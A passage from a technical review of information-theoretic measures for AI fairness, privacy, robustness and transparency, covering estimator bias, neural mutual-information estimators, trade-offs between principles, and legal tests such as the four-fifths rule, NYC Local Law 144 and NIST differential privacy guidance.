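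This limit hardly matters for fairness, because information about a group attribute can't exceed the attribute's entropy, which is at most 0.69 nats for two groups. It does matter for images and text, which can leak hundreds of nats. Certifying the 414-nat difference between Kumar and colleagues' two MNIST releases would take about $10^{89}$ samples.

### Counting makes fair models look unfair

When the variables have few possible values, an auditor can count how often each combination occurs and put the proportions into the measure's formula. Entropy estimates made this way tend to be too low, because a small sample misses some values and makes others look more common than they are. According to *SENECA* (2026), no estimator of entropy is unbiased in general, and the best choice depends on how well the sample covers the possible values. *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025) compares 18 estimators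 and warns that the bias can be severe when the sample is small relative to the number of values.

Estimates of semantic entropy tend to be too low when they are based on few sampled answers. If a model chooses among ten equally likely meanings, the true entropy is 3.32 bits, but ten sampled answers give about 2.55 bits on average, so the model looks more certain than it is. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found this underestimation at typical sample sizes. Its correction accounts for meanings the sample missed, but can make the estimate too high when a very rare meaning turns up early.

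Mutual information computed from counts tends to be too high. It equals the entropies of the two variables minus the entropy of the pair. The pair has the most possible values, so its entropy is the most underestimated, and subtracting it leaves too much. For the separation measure $I(\hat Y;Z|Y)$, Xu gives the leading term of the bias:

$$\frac{K_Y\,(K_{\hat Y}-1)\,(K_Z-1)}{2n}$$

Here $K_Y$, $K_{\hat Y}$ and $K_Z$ are the numbers of possible outcomes, predictions and groups, and $n$ is the number of records. With two of each, the bias is $1/n$, which is a negligible 0.001 nats for 1,000 records. Xu's occupation data have 20 outcomes, 20 predictions and nine groups. The table compares the formula with a direct calculation for a perfectly fair model, assuming all categories are equally common.

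| Records | Bias from the formula (nats) | Average estimate for a fair model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.04 | 1.4 |
| 2,500 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 576,000 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

At 2,500 records, roughly the size of the dataset's smaller version, the formula gives a bias of 0.61 nats, or 0.88 bits. That is seven times the 0.125 bits in the loan example, where approval rates differed by 40 percentage points. An auditor who didn't correct the estimate for this bias would wrongly conclude that a fair model was seriously discriminatory.

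The formula becomes accurate only as the sample grows. At 500 records it gives an impossible answer, above the maximum of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ nats for information about nine groups. Even 2,500 records are fewer than the 3,600 combinations of outcome, prediction and group, so 0.61 is only a rough guide. The formula also assumes counts of definite predictions, whereas Xu's training penalty averages predicted probabilities and may have a different bias.

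An auditor can check for this bias by shuffling the group labels among people with the same outcome and repeating the calculation. Shuffling removes any real connection between group and prediction, so any connection the calculation still shows is due to chance. If the original estimate is no higher than the shuffled ones, the auditor has found no evidence of unfairness.

Developers still compute such penalties from very small samples. *FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) trains a model to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from retinal images. It describes each image by its similarity to 64 learned patterns, and penalises the mutual information between these patterns and patients' race, gender, ethnicity and language. Each estimate uses a batch of 32 patients, so if only one of them belongs to a group, that patient's image represents the whole group. The penalty may still be useful,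 since the full method had better average fairness scores than versions without it, but its value in a batch is not a reliable measure of how much information the images contain about race.

### Neural estimates of large amounts of information

Counting doesn't work for photographs, because almost every photograph is unique. Methods such as MINE, NWJ and CPC (also called InfoNCE) instead train a neural network, the critic, to distinguish genuine pairs from mismatched ones. A genuine pair might be a photograph and its noisy release, and a mismatched pair a photograph and the noisy release of a different photograph. The better the critic separates them, the higher the estimate. In theory, each method gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

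McAllester and Stratos tested these methods on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, with 128 samples in each training step. They also tested their own method, which fits one model to $X$ alone and another to $X$ given $Y$, then subtracts the second model's average code length from the first's. The table gives the results in nats.

| True value | MINE | CPC | Difference of code lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
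| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

CPC's estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 4.85 nats here. The difference of code lengths was far more accurate, but it can be too high or too low because each average code length is an upper bound on an entropy. On pairs of English and German sentences, this difference was 54.7 bits for genuine translations and −2.6 bits for shuffled pairs, although mutual information can't be negative. The Gaussian test also favoured all the methods, because the researchers tuned each one using the true answer.

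Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that even a perfect critic can give very unstable estimates. With $n$ mismatched pairs, the variance of the NWJ estimate is at least

$$\frac{e^{I(X;Y)}-1}{n}$$

A standard error of 0.1 nats requires at least 172 pairs when the true value is 1 nat and at least 2.2 million when it is 10 nats.

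Song and Ermon also devised three tests that don't require knowing the true value. An estimate should be zero for independent variables, should not rise when a variable is processed further, and should double for two independent copies of the same pair. They applied the tests to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, using a whole image as one variable and its top rows as the other.

No method passed all three tests. The method based on generative models, which learn the distribution of the images, failed the independence test and did poorly on the processing test with CIFAR-10. MINE did poorly on the processing test with MNIST. All the critic-based methods, including Song and Ermon's own SMILE, failed the doubling test unless only a few rows were visible. With more rows, the estimate for two images was about the same as for one. An auditor using such a method could conclude that releasing two people's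 photographs leaks no more than releasing one person's.

### Lower bounds can hide a leak

A lower bound on information is useful when a developer wants the true value to be high. If an explanation carries at least 2 bits about a model's output, a tighter bound can only raise that figure. For leakage, however, a weak critic can underestimate the information and make a system look safe, just as a weak discriminator can make decisions look fair.

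Attempts to remove group attributes from a model's internal representation have repeatedly left behind information that the adversary used in training did not detect. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a text model against an adversary that predicted a protected attribute such as race. The adversary's accuracy stayed near chance throughout training, yet a classifier trained afterwards could still recover some of the attribute. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) found the same when the later classifier was a simple logistic regression, although the adversarial training had removed part of the information.

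*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) gives an example with chest X-rays. After one treatment to remove demographic information, linear probes performed close to chance, but nonlinear probes had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.91, compared with 0.96 without any treatment. An auditor who used only linear probes would have missed most of the remaining demographic information.

### Upper bounds that may not hold

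A developer who wants to limit leakage needs an upper bound, as *Bottlenecks CLUB* (2022) points out. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, propose one that compares genuine and mismatched pairs:

$$I_{\text{CLUB}} = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[\log p(y|x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\mathbb{E}_{p(y)}[\log p(y|x)]$$

The first term averages the log probability of $y$ given $x$ over genuine pairs, and the second does so over mismatched pairs. In the loan example, with sex as $x$ and the decision as $y$, the bound is 0.26 bits, about twice the true value of 0.125 bits.

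The average of $\log p(y|x)$ over genuine pairs, minus its average over mismatched pairs, is an upper bound on the mutual information between $x$ and $y$. The developer can compute it if they know $p(y|x)$, for example because they designed the noise that turns $x$ into $y$. Otherwise they have to train a model $q(y|x)$ to approximate it, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the result is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. For example, a model that ignores $x$ gives genuine and mismatched pairs the same average score, so the estimate is zero however much information $y$ carries about $x$. Cheng and colleagues prove that the bound still holds if $q$ is closer to the true joint distribution than to the distribution of mismatched pairs, but the developer can't easily verify this without knowing the distribution they are trying to approximate.

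Some later users have overlooked the condition. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) claims to prove that the bound holds for any $q$, but the model that ignores $x$ is a counterexample.

### Recent benchmarks

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) builds tests from real images with known mutual information. For example, if two images always show the same digit but are otherwise unrelated, they share $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats. The table gives the errors in nats. KSG estimates information from the distances between neighbouring data points, and MINDE-C uses a generative model.

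| Data | True value | MINE | NWJ | MINDE-C | KSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, compressed to 16 numbers per image | 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| MNIST pixels, same digit | 2.3 | 0.40 | 1.36 | 0.51 | Too slow |
| MNIST pixels, related brightness | 5.0 | 2.30 | 3.49 | 0.93 | Too slow |

No method was best everywhere. KSG did well in low dimensions, while MINDE-C did better with large amounts of information but tended to overestimate when samples were few. Some methods failed completely even on the compressed images. WKL, another method based on neighbouring points, had an error equal to the true value at almost every level, as if it always returned zero. MINDE-J, a variant of MINDE-C, was off by about 4 nats when the images shared no information.

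Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing the data first, which greatly improved the neural estimates. In a privacy audit, however, compression can discard details that an attacker would use. For example, a network trained to recognise objects may drop the background of a photograph, even though the background could reveal where somebody lives.

Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, found that KSG, MINE and InfoNCE almost completely failed above 100 dimensions with 2,000 samples. On numerical descriptions of proteins, with 1,024 dimensions and true mutual information of up to 1 bit, MINE and InfoNCE nearly always missed this information. Gowri and colleagues' own method learns a small representation of each variable that helps to predict the other, then applies KSG. It stayed accurate in thousands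 of dimensions, but only when a few underlying dimensions accounted for the relationship. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) also studies data with this kind of structure, and warns that SMILE can overestimate large amounts of information, even though it was derived from a lower bound.

### When an estimate is reliable

The quantities are often easiest to estimate in audits of group fairness. With yes-or-no decisions and two groups with thousands of records each, simple counts give accurate enough estimates, and an auditor can calculate the remaining uncertainty. Each additional outcome, prediction or group requires more records. If the score is continuous, the auditor has to either sort its values into ranges, which can hide differences, or train a model.

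A developer can get a reliable upper limit on leakage from images, text or internal representations by adding noise with a known distribution, as in the Gaussian mechanism or the information bottleneck of Alemi and colleagues. The probability of each output given the input is then known, so there is no need to train a critic network to estimate it. PAC Privacy also adds known noise, but it sets the amount by simulation, so it depends on simulating the data correctly.

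Even when the developer knows the noise distribution, they need a limit on how large a record can be. The Gaussian formula uses the average squared size of a record, which a sample can underestimate if a few rare records are extremely large. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the developer can calculate the largest possible average. For incomes or medical costs, the developer can cap the values before adding the noise.

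## Conflicts between principles, and requirements that have no measure

Even an accurate estimate covers only one requirement and depends on choices made before it is computed. The table compares the eight measures on both points.

| What it is for | Quantity | What a value of zero guarantees | Average or worst case | What people must choose first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, interpretability and transfer (Kumar and colleagues) | $-H(t\mid x)$ | For discrete data, that the release reveals everything; for continuous data, nothing | Average | Private variable, interpretable parameters, units |
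| Group fairness | $I(\hat Y;Z)$ | Equal approval rates | Average over people | Group attribute, and which of the three criteria applies |
| Justified differences | Non-exempt disparity | The critical features account for any influence of the group attribute | Average | Exempt (critical) features, causal model |
| Private releases | $I(X;M(X))$ | The output doesn't help any attacker | Average over datasets and outputs | Data distribution or pool, budget |
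| Memorisation | Bits saved relative to a reference model | The audited model predicts the text no better than the reference model | One text and one model | Reference model |
| Robustness | $I(T;X)$ | The representation ignores the input | Average over inputs | Size of the penalty |
| Transparency | $I(X_S;Y)$ | The explanation reveals nothing about the model's output | Average over inputs | Number of features, and who or what reads them |
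| Warnings of error | Semantic entropy | All sampled answers mean the same | One question | Grouping tool, number of samples, threshold |

A score of zero is a protection in itself only for the measures of group fairness, justified differences and private releases. For example, a memorisation score of zero may only mean that the reference model was also trained on the text, and ten identical wrong answers have a semantic entropy of zero. None of the eight measures provides a worst-case guarantee of the kind that differential privacy does.

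A system can also reach zero on these measures without being useful. If it gives everybody the same answer, its decisions carry no information about sex, its outputs carry none about the training data, and its sampled answers always agree. An objective that combines several principles therefore needs a term that rewards usefulness.

### One form for privacy and fairness

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive their two training objectives from a pair of constrained problems. For privacy, the representation $Y$ should reveal as little as possible about the sensitive attribute $S$ while keeping at least $r$ bits of other information about the data $X$:

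$$\min I(S;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(X;Y|S)\ge r$$

For fairness, the constraint concerns the outcome $T$ instead, $I(T;Y|S)\ge r$, and the representation should also drop whatever is irrelevant to that outcome. Since the encoder computes $Y$ from $X$ alone, the chain rule gives $I(X;Y)=I(S;Y)+I(X;Y|S)$. A penalty with weight $\lambda$ on the constraint then becomes

$$I(S;Y)-\lambda I(X;Y|S) = I(X;Y)-(\lambda+1)\,I(X;Y|S)$$

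The right-hand side is their privacy objective with $\gamma=\lambda+1$, and the same step works for fairness. In practice, a developer can take a standard compression network and give its decoder the sensitive attribute as an extra input. The encoder then doesn't need to use capacity on information that the decoder already has.

This proves that the two problems have nearly the same form, but it doesn't show how much protecting either privacy or fairness reduces usefulness. No objective in the paper protects both at once.

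The experiments show a conflict between two measures of fairness. On the Adult census data, raising the weight on useful information increased accuracy and widened the gap between men and women in positive predictions, but narrowed the gap in error rates. At a low weight of 1.96, a logistic regression had no gap in positive predictions and a gap of 0.19 in error rates. A classifier that predicted a low income for everybody would produce almost the same figures, because it would misclassify only the high earners, who are far more common among men.

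### What zero leakage costs

Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, fix the leakage at exactly zero instead of penalising it. They look for a representation $U$ that solves

$$\max I(U;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(X;U)\le R,\quad I(S;U)=0$$

where $Y$ is now the useful variable and $R$ limits how much the representation may keep about the input.

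Their test uses four equally common inputs, numbered 1 to 4 here. The private variable depends only on whether the input is in the first pair (1 and 2) or the second (3 and 4). The useful outcome has a probability of 40%, 20%, 30% and 10% for inputs 1 to 4 respectively. A release that shows only whether the number is odd or even reveals nothing about the pair, but the outcome has a probability of 35% for odd numbers and 15% for even ones. This release keeps about 0.039 of the 0.050 bits that the input carries about the outcome.

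The small loss depends on these particular probabilities. If they were 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, the input would carry more information about the outcome (0.091 bits), but a perfectly private release could keep none of it, because everything useful would depend on the pair. In general, a useful private release exists only if some shift in the mix of inputs changes the distribution of the outcome without changing that of the private variable.

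Zhong and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a point that approximately satisfies the conditions for an optimum. They don't prove a general law for how much useful information is lost when privacy is perfect. In the test, their solutions carried slightly less useful information than ordinary bottleneck methods at the same rate, and the leakage was zero to numerical precision. The algorithm needs the full joint distribution of input, outcome and private variable, which a developer rarely has.

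### Privacy against robustness

On the worst-case view of robustness, a representation should keep a lot of information about the input even under attack. Privacy pulls the other way, at least for sensitive attributes. Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, try to reconcile the two by training a representation $z$ of the input $x$ with three aims:

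- Minimise $I(z;u)$, the information about a private attribute $u$.
- Maximise $I(x;z|u)$, the other information about the input.
- Maximise the same conditional information when an attacker has altered the input as harmfully as possible.

Their main theorem concerns a private attribute with two values. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two groups in how often the true label is positive. Let $A$ be the best attacker's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for certainty. If the representation has size at most $R$ and the classifier's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the representation, then

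$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \Delta - 2RL\,A$$

As printed, "error" in the theorem means the overall error rate, but the bound fails for that rate. Take the lender with five men and five women, of whom four men and two women would repay. Approving three men and three women reveals nothing about sex, so $A=0$, and $\Delta$ is 0.4. But the lender makes only two mistakes in ten decisions, an error rate of 0.2. The bound does hold for the sum of the two groups' error rates, which is 0.4 here.

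Even in that form, the theorem often rules nothing out. If positive labels are equally common in both groups, $\Delta$ is zero and the bound allows perfect accuracy together with perfect privacy. With $R=10$ and $L=5$, the bound excludes nothing unless the attacker's advantage is below $\Delta/100$.

Zhang and colleagues present a bound on error under attack as an inherent trade-off between robustness and privacy, but it mostly restates the almost identical bound on ordinary error. A classifier that makes mistakes on ordinary inputs also makes them when an attacker may alter those inputs, so their bound doesn't show that resisting attacks requires giving up privacy.

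A toy experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The data lie on two small circles side by side. The label is which circle a point is on, and the private attribute is whether the point is in the upper or lower half. A representation that kept only the left-or-right position would be accurate, robust and private. When they added the privacy term, the trained representation's accuracy fell from 99% to 85%, and its accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 75%. This loss must come from the training method, since the data don't require any, though Zhang and colleagues interpret it as confirming the trade-off.

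Tests on real data also show losses. The table gives some of the settings, with the accuracy of random guessing in brackets.

| Data and private attribute | Weight on privacy | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attacker guesses attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 0 | 91% | 87% | 81% (50%) |
| CelebA, gender | 0.1 | 88% | 84% | 75% (50%) |
| CelebA, gender | 0.9 | 81% | 71% | 57% (50%) |
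| Loans, race | 0 | 74% | 45% | 92% (70%) |
| Loans, race | 0.1 | 68% | 40% | 72% (70%) |
| Adult, gender | 0 | 68% | 63% | 88% (55%) |
| Adult, gender | 0.1 | 65% | 55% | 59% (55%) |

Training for robustness alone clearly leaves the private attribute exposed. It is less clear why robustness falls when privacy is added, because Zhang and colleagues lowered the weight on robustness whenever they raised the weight on privacy. On CelebA, they lowered the robustness weight from 0.5 to 0.05. On Adult, they lowered it only from 0.5 to 0.45 between the two rows, so the drop in robustness from 63% to 55% is better evidence of a real conflict with privacy. All the robustness scores come from a ten-step attack, which is much weaker than AutoAttack.

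Handling robustness and privacy together brought only a small benefit. On CelebA, combining an existing method for each gave 84% accuracy, 79% accuracy under attack, and 65% accuracy for the privacy attacker. The best compromise from the joint method gave 85%, 79% and 62%.

A last theorem limits how often any attacker can guess the attribute:

$$P(\text{correct}) \le 1-\frac{H(u|z)}{2\log_2\big(6/H(u|z)\big)}$$

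If a 50-50 attribute is independent of the representation, $H(u|z)$ is 1 bit and every attacker is right exactly half the time, but the formula's upper bound on the attacker's accuracy is 81%. For the loan decision, where the best guess at the applicant's sex is right 70% of the time, the bound is 84%. The theorem behind PAC Privacy, applied to the same 0.125 bits of mutual information, gives a bound of 70.5%.

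### Separate budgets for privacy and fairness

*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* also covers two principles, but it analyses each under its own constraint and doesn't impose both together. It asks whether a limit on leakage also stops a model from overfitting. Let $W$ be the trained model, $X$ the private part of the training data and $Y$ the labels. Then

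$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;X) + H(Y|X)$$

A privacy limit restricts what the model can memorise about the labels only to the extent that the private data determine them. Suppose each label equals a private yes-or-no fact in 90% of cases. Even with zero leakage and unlimited data, the bound allows a gap of 40 percentage points between the error rates on training data and on new data. If the label always equals the private fact, a total leakage of 1 nat over 10,000 records limits the gap to 0.7 points. Both figures are upper limits, and a private model's gap in the first case may be much smaller than 40 points.

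The same argument applies to fairness, with the group attribute in place of the private data. A model can be independent of sex and still memorise everything else about its training sample.

A stronger guarantee against overfitting can come with worse privacy. Suppose 100 people's labels are private yes-or-no facts, both answers are equally likely, and the model leaks 6.9 nats in total. If it leaks the same amount about everyone, the record-by-record version of the bound limits the overfitting gap to about 19 percentage points. If it instead fully reveals ten people's facts and nothing about the other 90, the limit falls to about 6 points. The paper warns that this is no reason to concentrate leakage on a few people.

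When developers keep updating a model, the total leakage is the sum of what each update leaks, conditional on what earlier updates revealed. Everything that depends on the data counts toward this total, including decisions about when to stop training and any validation scores or results for each group that the developer publishes. Transparency and outside auditing can therefore reduce privacy, although totals for large groups should reveal little.

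The fairness analysis has three information budgets, all in nats: one for the group attribute, one for the other features, and one for both together. The joint budget determines whether a fairness statistic from the training data will hold for the population. The paper warns against combining or exchanging the budgets. A model can reveal almost nothing about group membership while memorising the features, so a small budget for the group attribute doesn't imply a small joint budget.

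### Why a shared unit doesn't set an exchange rate

Every term in these objectives is in bits or nats, so a developer can add them without converting units. But these units measure how much uncertainty falls, whatever the uncertainty is about. Suppose a hospital discloses every patient's status for a stigmatised disease that affects three people in a thousand. This reveals about 0.03 bits per patient. Disclosing who is left-handed, if one patient in ten is, reveals 0.47 bits, roughly sixteen times as much, although hardly anybody would mind.

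Losing a bit of diagnostic information and leaking a bit of training data cause different kinds of harm. If a diagnostic model carries less information about who has a tumour, it harms future patients through missed diagnoses and needless biopsies. If it leaks its training data, it harms past patients. The hospital can retrain an inaccurate model, but it can't take back a disclosure. The definition of mutual information doesn't determine how many missed tumours a model would have to prevent to justify disclosing one patient's diagnosis.

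Setting weights in a joint objective doesn't resolve this question either. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the same privacy weight of 0.1 gave very different amounts of protection, leaving the attacker 25 percentage points above guessing on CelebA, four on Adult and two on Loans. A developer can try many weights and plot the results, but someone still has to choose a point on the curve, preferably after translating the bits into attackers' success rates, approval rates and diagnostic errors.

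Principles don't always conflict. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, cite one study in which fairness and robustness improved together and another in which improving some principles required giving up others. They also describe work on mortgage lending that leaves the trade-off to decision-makers, with measures designed for that specific use. This lets people see and challenge the value judgement.

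### Coverage of the seven requirements

Any trade-off calculated in bits also omits the requirements that have no measure. The table applies the Expert Group's seven requirements to the eight cases.

| Requirement | Information-theoretic measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Yes, for differences between groups | Accessibility, involving the people affected |
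| Privacy and data governance | Yes, for leakage | Quality of the data, legitimate access |
| Technical robustness and safety | Partial: information lost under attack, semantic entropy | Security of the wider system, fallback plans, consistent errors |
| Transparency | Partial: information in an explanation | Traceability, whether people understand, telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Human agency and oversight | None | Everything |
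| Accountability | None | Everything |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Everything |

Measures from outside information theory have gaps too. McCormack and Bendechache searched for any criteria that researchers use to evaluate the seven requirements, and drew their findings from 63 publications. Fairness had the most developed metrics. Robustness and safety also had many, including simulated attacks and scores for how severe, likely and detectable a failure is. For transparency they found mainly checklists, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what companies disclose about their models. On that index, companies disclosed almost nothing about how their models affect the people and markets that use them.

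Human oversight had hardly any quantitative measures. Researchers suggested asking whether staff have had training, whether a person can stop the system, and whether users are satisfied with it. One obvious information-theoretic measure is the conditional entropy of the final decision given the system's recommendation. It is zero if human reviewers never change the result, but that could be because they are attentive and the system is always right. It would be high if they overruled the system at random. Semantic entropy can help decide which answers a person should check, but it doesn't measure how well they check them.

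For accountability, McCormack and Bendechache found little beyond questions about documentation, risk management and whether an outsider can trace a decision. An auditor can use mutual information to find a problem, but accountability concerns who then has to answer for it and whether the people it harmed get redress. Both depend on laws, contracts and institutions, which no distribution over a model's inputs and outputs describes.

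McCormack and Bendechache knew of no existing metrics for societal well-being. This requirement covers jobs, culture, disinformation and the environment. Some parts are easy to measure in other units, such as electricity use in kilowatt-hours, and entropy would add nothing. Others, such as the effect on democratic debate, have no agreed definition.

### Whether the number measures the requirement

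Even a "yes" in the table assumes that the quantity measures what people mean by fairness or privacy. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) examines this assumption using construct validity, a concept from the social sciences. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, so researchers infer it from something observable, such as income. Fairness is also a construct, so a formula for it is a hypothesis about how fairness shows up in data. Jacobs and Wallach argue that users should test this hypothesis before relying on the formula.

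Several of the tests they describe reveal weaknesses in the eight measures:

- Content validity: does the measure cover the whole construct? Equal approval rates leave out whether a blind applicant can use the application form.
- Convergent validity: does it agree with other measures of the same thing? L2X's one-pixel explanations scored well with its own predictor but badly with EVAL-X, an independent one.
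- Discriminant validity: does it stay separate from other constructs? Kumar and colleagues' interpretability score mostly follows accuracy.
- Consequential validity: what happens when people use it? An employer can lower the measured non-exempt disparity by declaring more features critical.

Researchers often choose a quantity for reasons that have little to do with these tests. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues say they chose mutual information mainly because it is tractable and let them connect the two problems. Those are sensible reasons for choosing a training penalty, but they don't support using the same quantity to certify that a system is fair.

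One reply to this criticism is that an imperfect measure can still expose failures that would go undetected if we waited for a perfectly valid one. A gap of 40 percentage points in approval rates needs an explanation, even without a complete theory of fairness. EVAL-X can give misleading explanations a good score, but it still exposed the problem with L2X's single-pixel explanations.

The reply is convincing when auditors use a bad score to start an investigation, but much weaker when they use a good score to end one, because the score doesn't measure the parts of the construct that the formula omits. Bad scores can also be false alarms, for example when the sample is small, so an auditor who finds one should look at the underlying rates and their causes before accusing anyone.

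### Tests in law and standards

Regulators that measure fairness numerically mostly use ratios of selection rates. In 1978, US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a four-fifths rule. Under this rule, agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The table compares this ratio with mutual information for two groups of equal size.

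| Selection rates | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 0.5 | Fails | 0.125 |
| 80% and 64% | 0.8 | Passes | 0.023 |
| 10% and 5% | 0.5 | Fails | 0.007 |
| 10% and 8% | 0.8 | Passes | 0.0009 |

Mutual information and the ratio of selection rates can rank employers in opposite orders. An employer who hires 10% of men and 5% of women fails the four-fifths rule, while one who hires 80% and 64% passes, even though the first employer's mutual information is less than a third of the second's. A fixed limit in bits therefore couldn't reproduce the rule. The ratio is also easier to explain, shows which group does worse, and doesn't shrink when that group is a small minority. But it depends on which result counts as favourable. Selection rates of 80% and 64% pass, although the second group's rejection rate of 36% is almost twice the first group's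 20%.

The rule is losing official support in the United States. According to NT Lakis, a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 found the Guidelines' framework inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The federal personnel office removed its references to the Guidelines, effective 31 July. The National Law Review reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its part of the Guidelines, and that its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Other agencies could continue to apply the Guidelines. DLA Piper's *US federal* updates describe the Justice Department's objection as constitutional, but advise employers to keep monitoring adverse impact.

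New York City uses the same kind of ratio without a pass mark. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The auditor may leave out categories with less than 2% of the data, which avoids unreliable ratios but leaves the smallest groups unexamined.

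If the tool produces a score, the auditor instead compares how often each group scores above the median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, but men have the 50 highest scores. The ratio of the two groups' rates is 1, which indicates parity, even if the employer interviews only those 50 men. The mutual information between the full score and sex would show the difference if there were enough applicants to estimate it.

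For privacy, official guidance favours a worst-case measure. In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. The differential privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ limits the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so it can also be expressed in nats. NIST doesn't prescribe one value of $\varepsilon$ for all uses. It tells evaluators to check also what the guarantee protects, since protecting one record is weaker than protecting a person who contributed hundreds. They should also examine the software, access controls and data collection, because a small $\varepsilon$ doesn't stop an attacker from copying the original database.

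The EU AI Act leaves more of the choice to developers. As McCormack and Bendechache summarise, providers of high-risk systems must document their metrics and thresholds for accuracy and robustness, along with potential discriminatory impacts. They must also report accuracy for specific groups and explain why their performance metrics are appropriate. The Act doesn't prescribe a fairness formula or a maximum leakage in bits, and the harmonised standard published in July 2026 covers quality management. In the meantime, international standards provide some methods, such as ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which divides robustness tests for neural networks into statistical, formal and empirical ones. A provider could include mutual information in its documentation, but would have to choose and justify the threshold.
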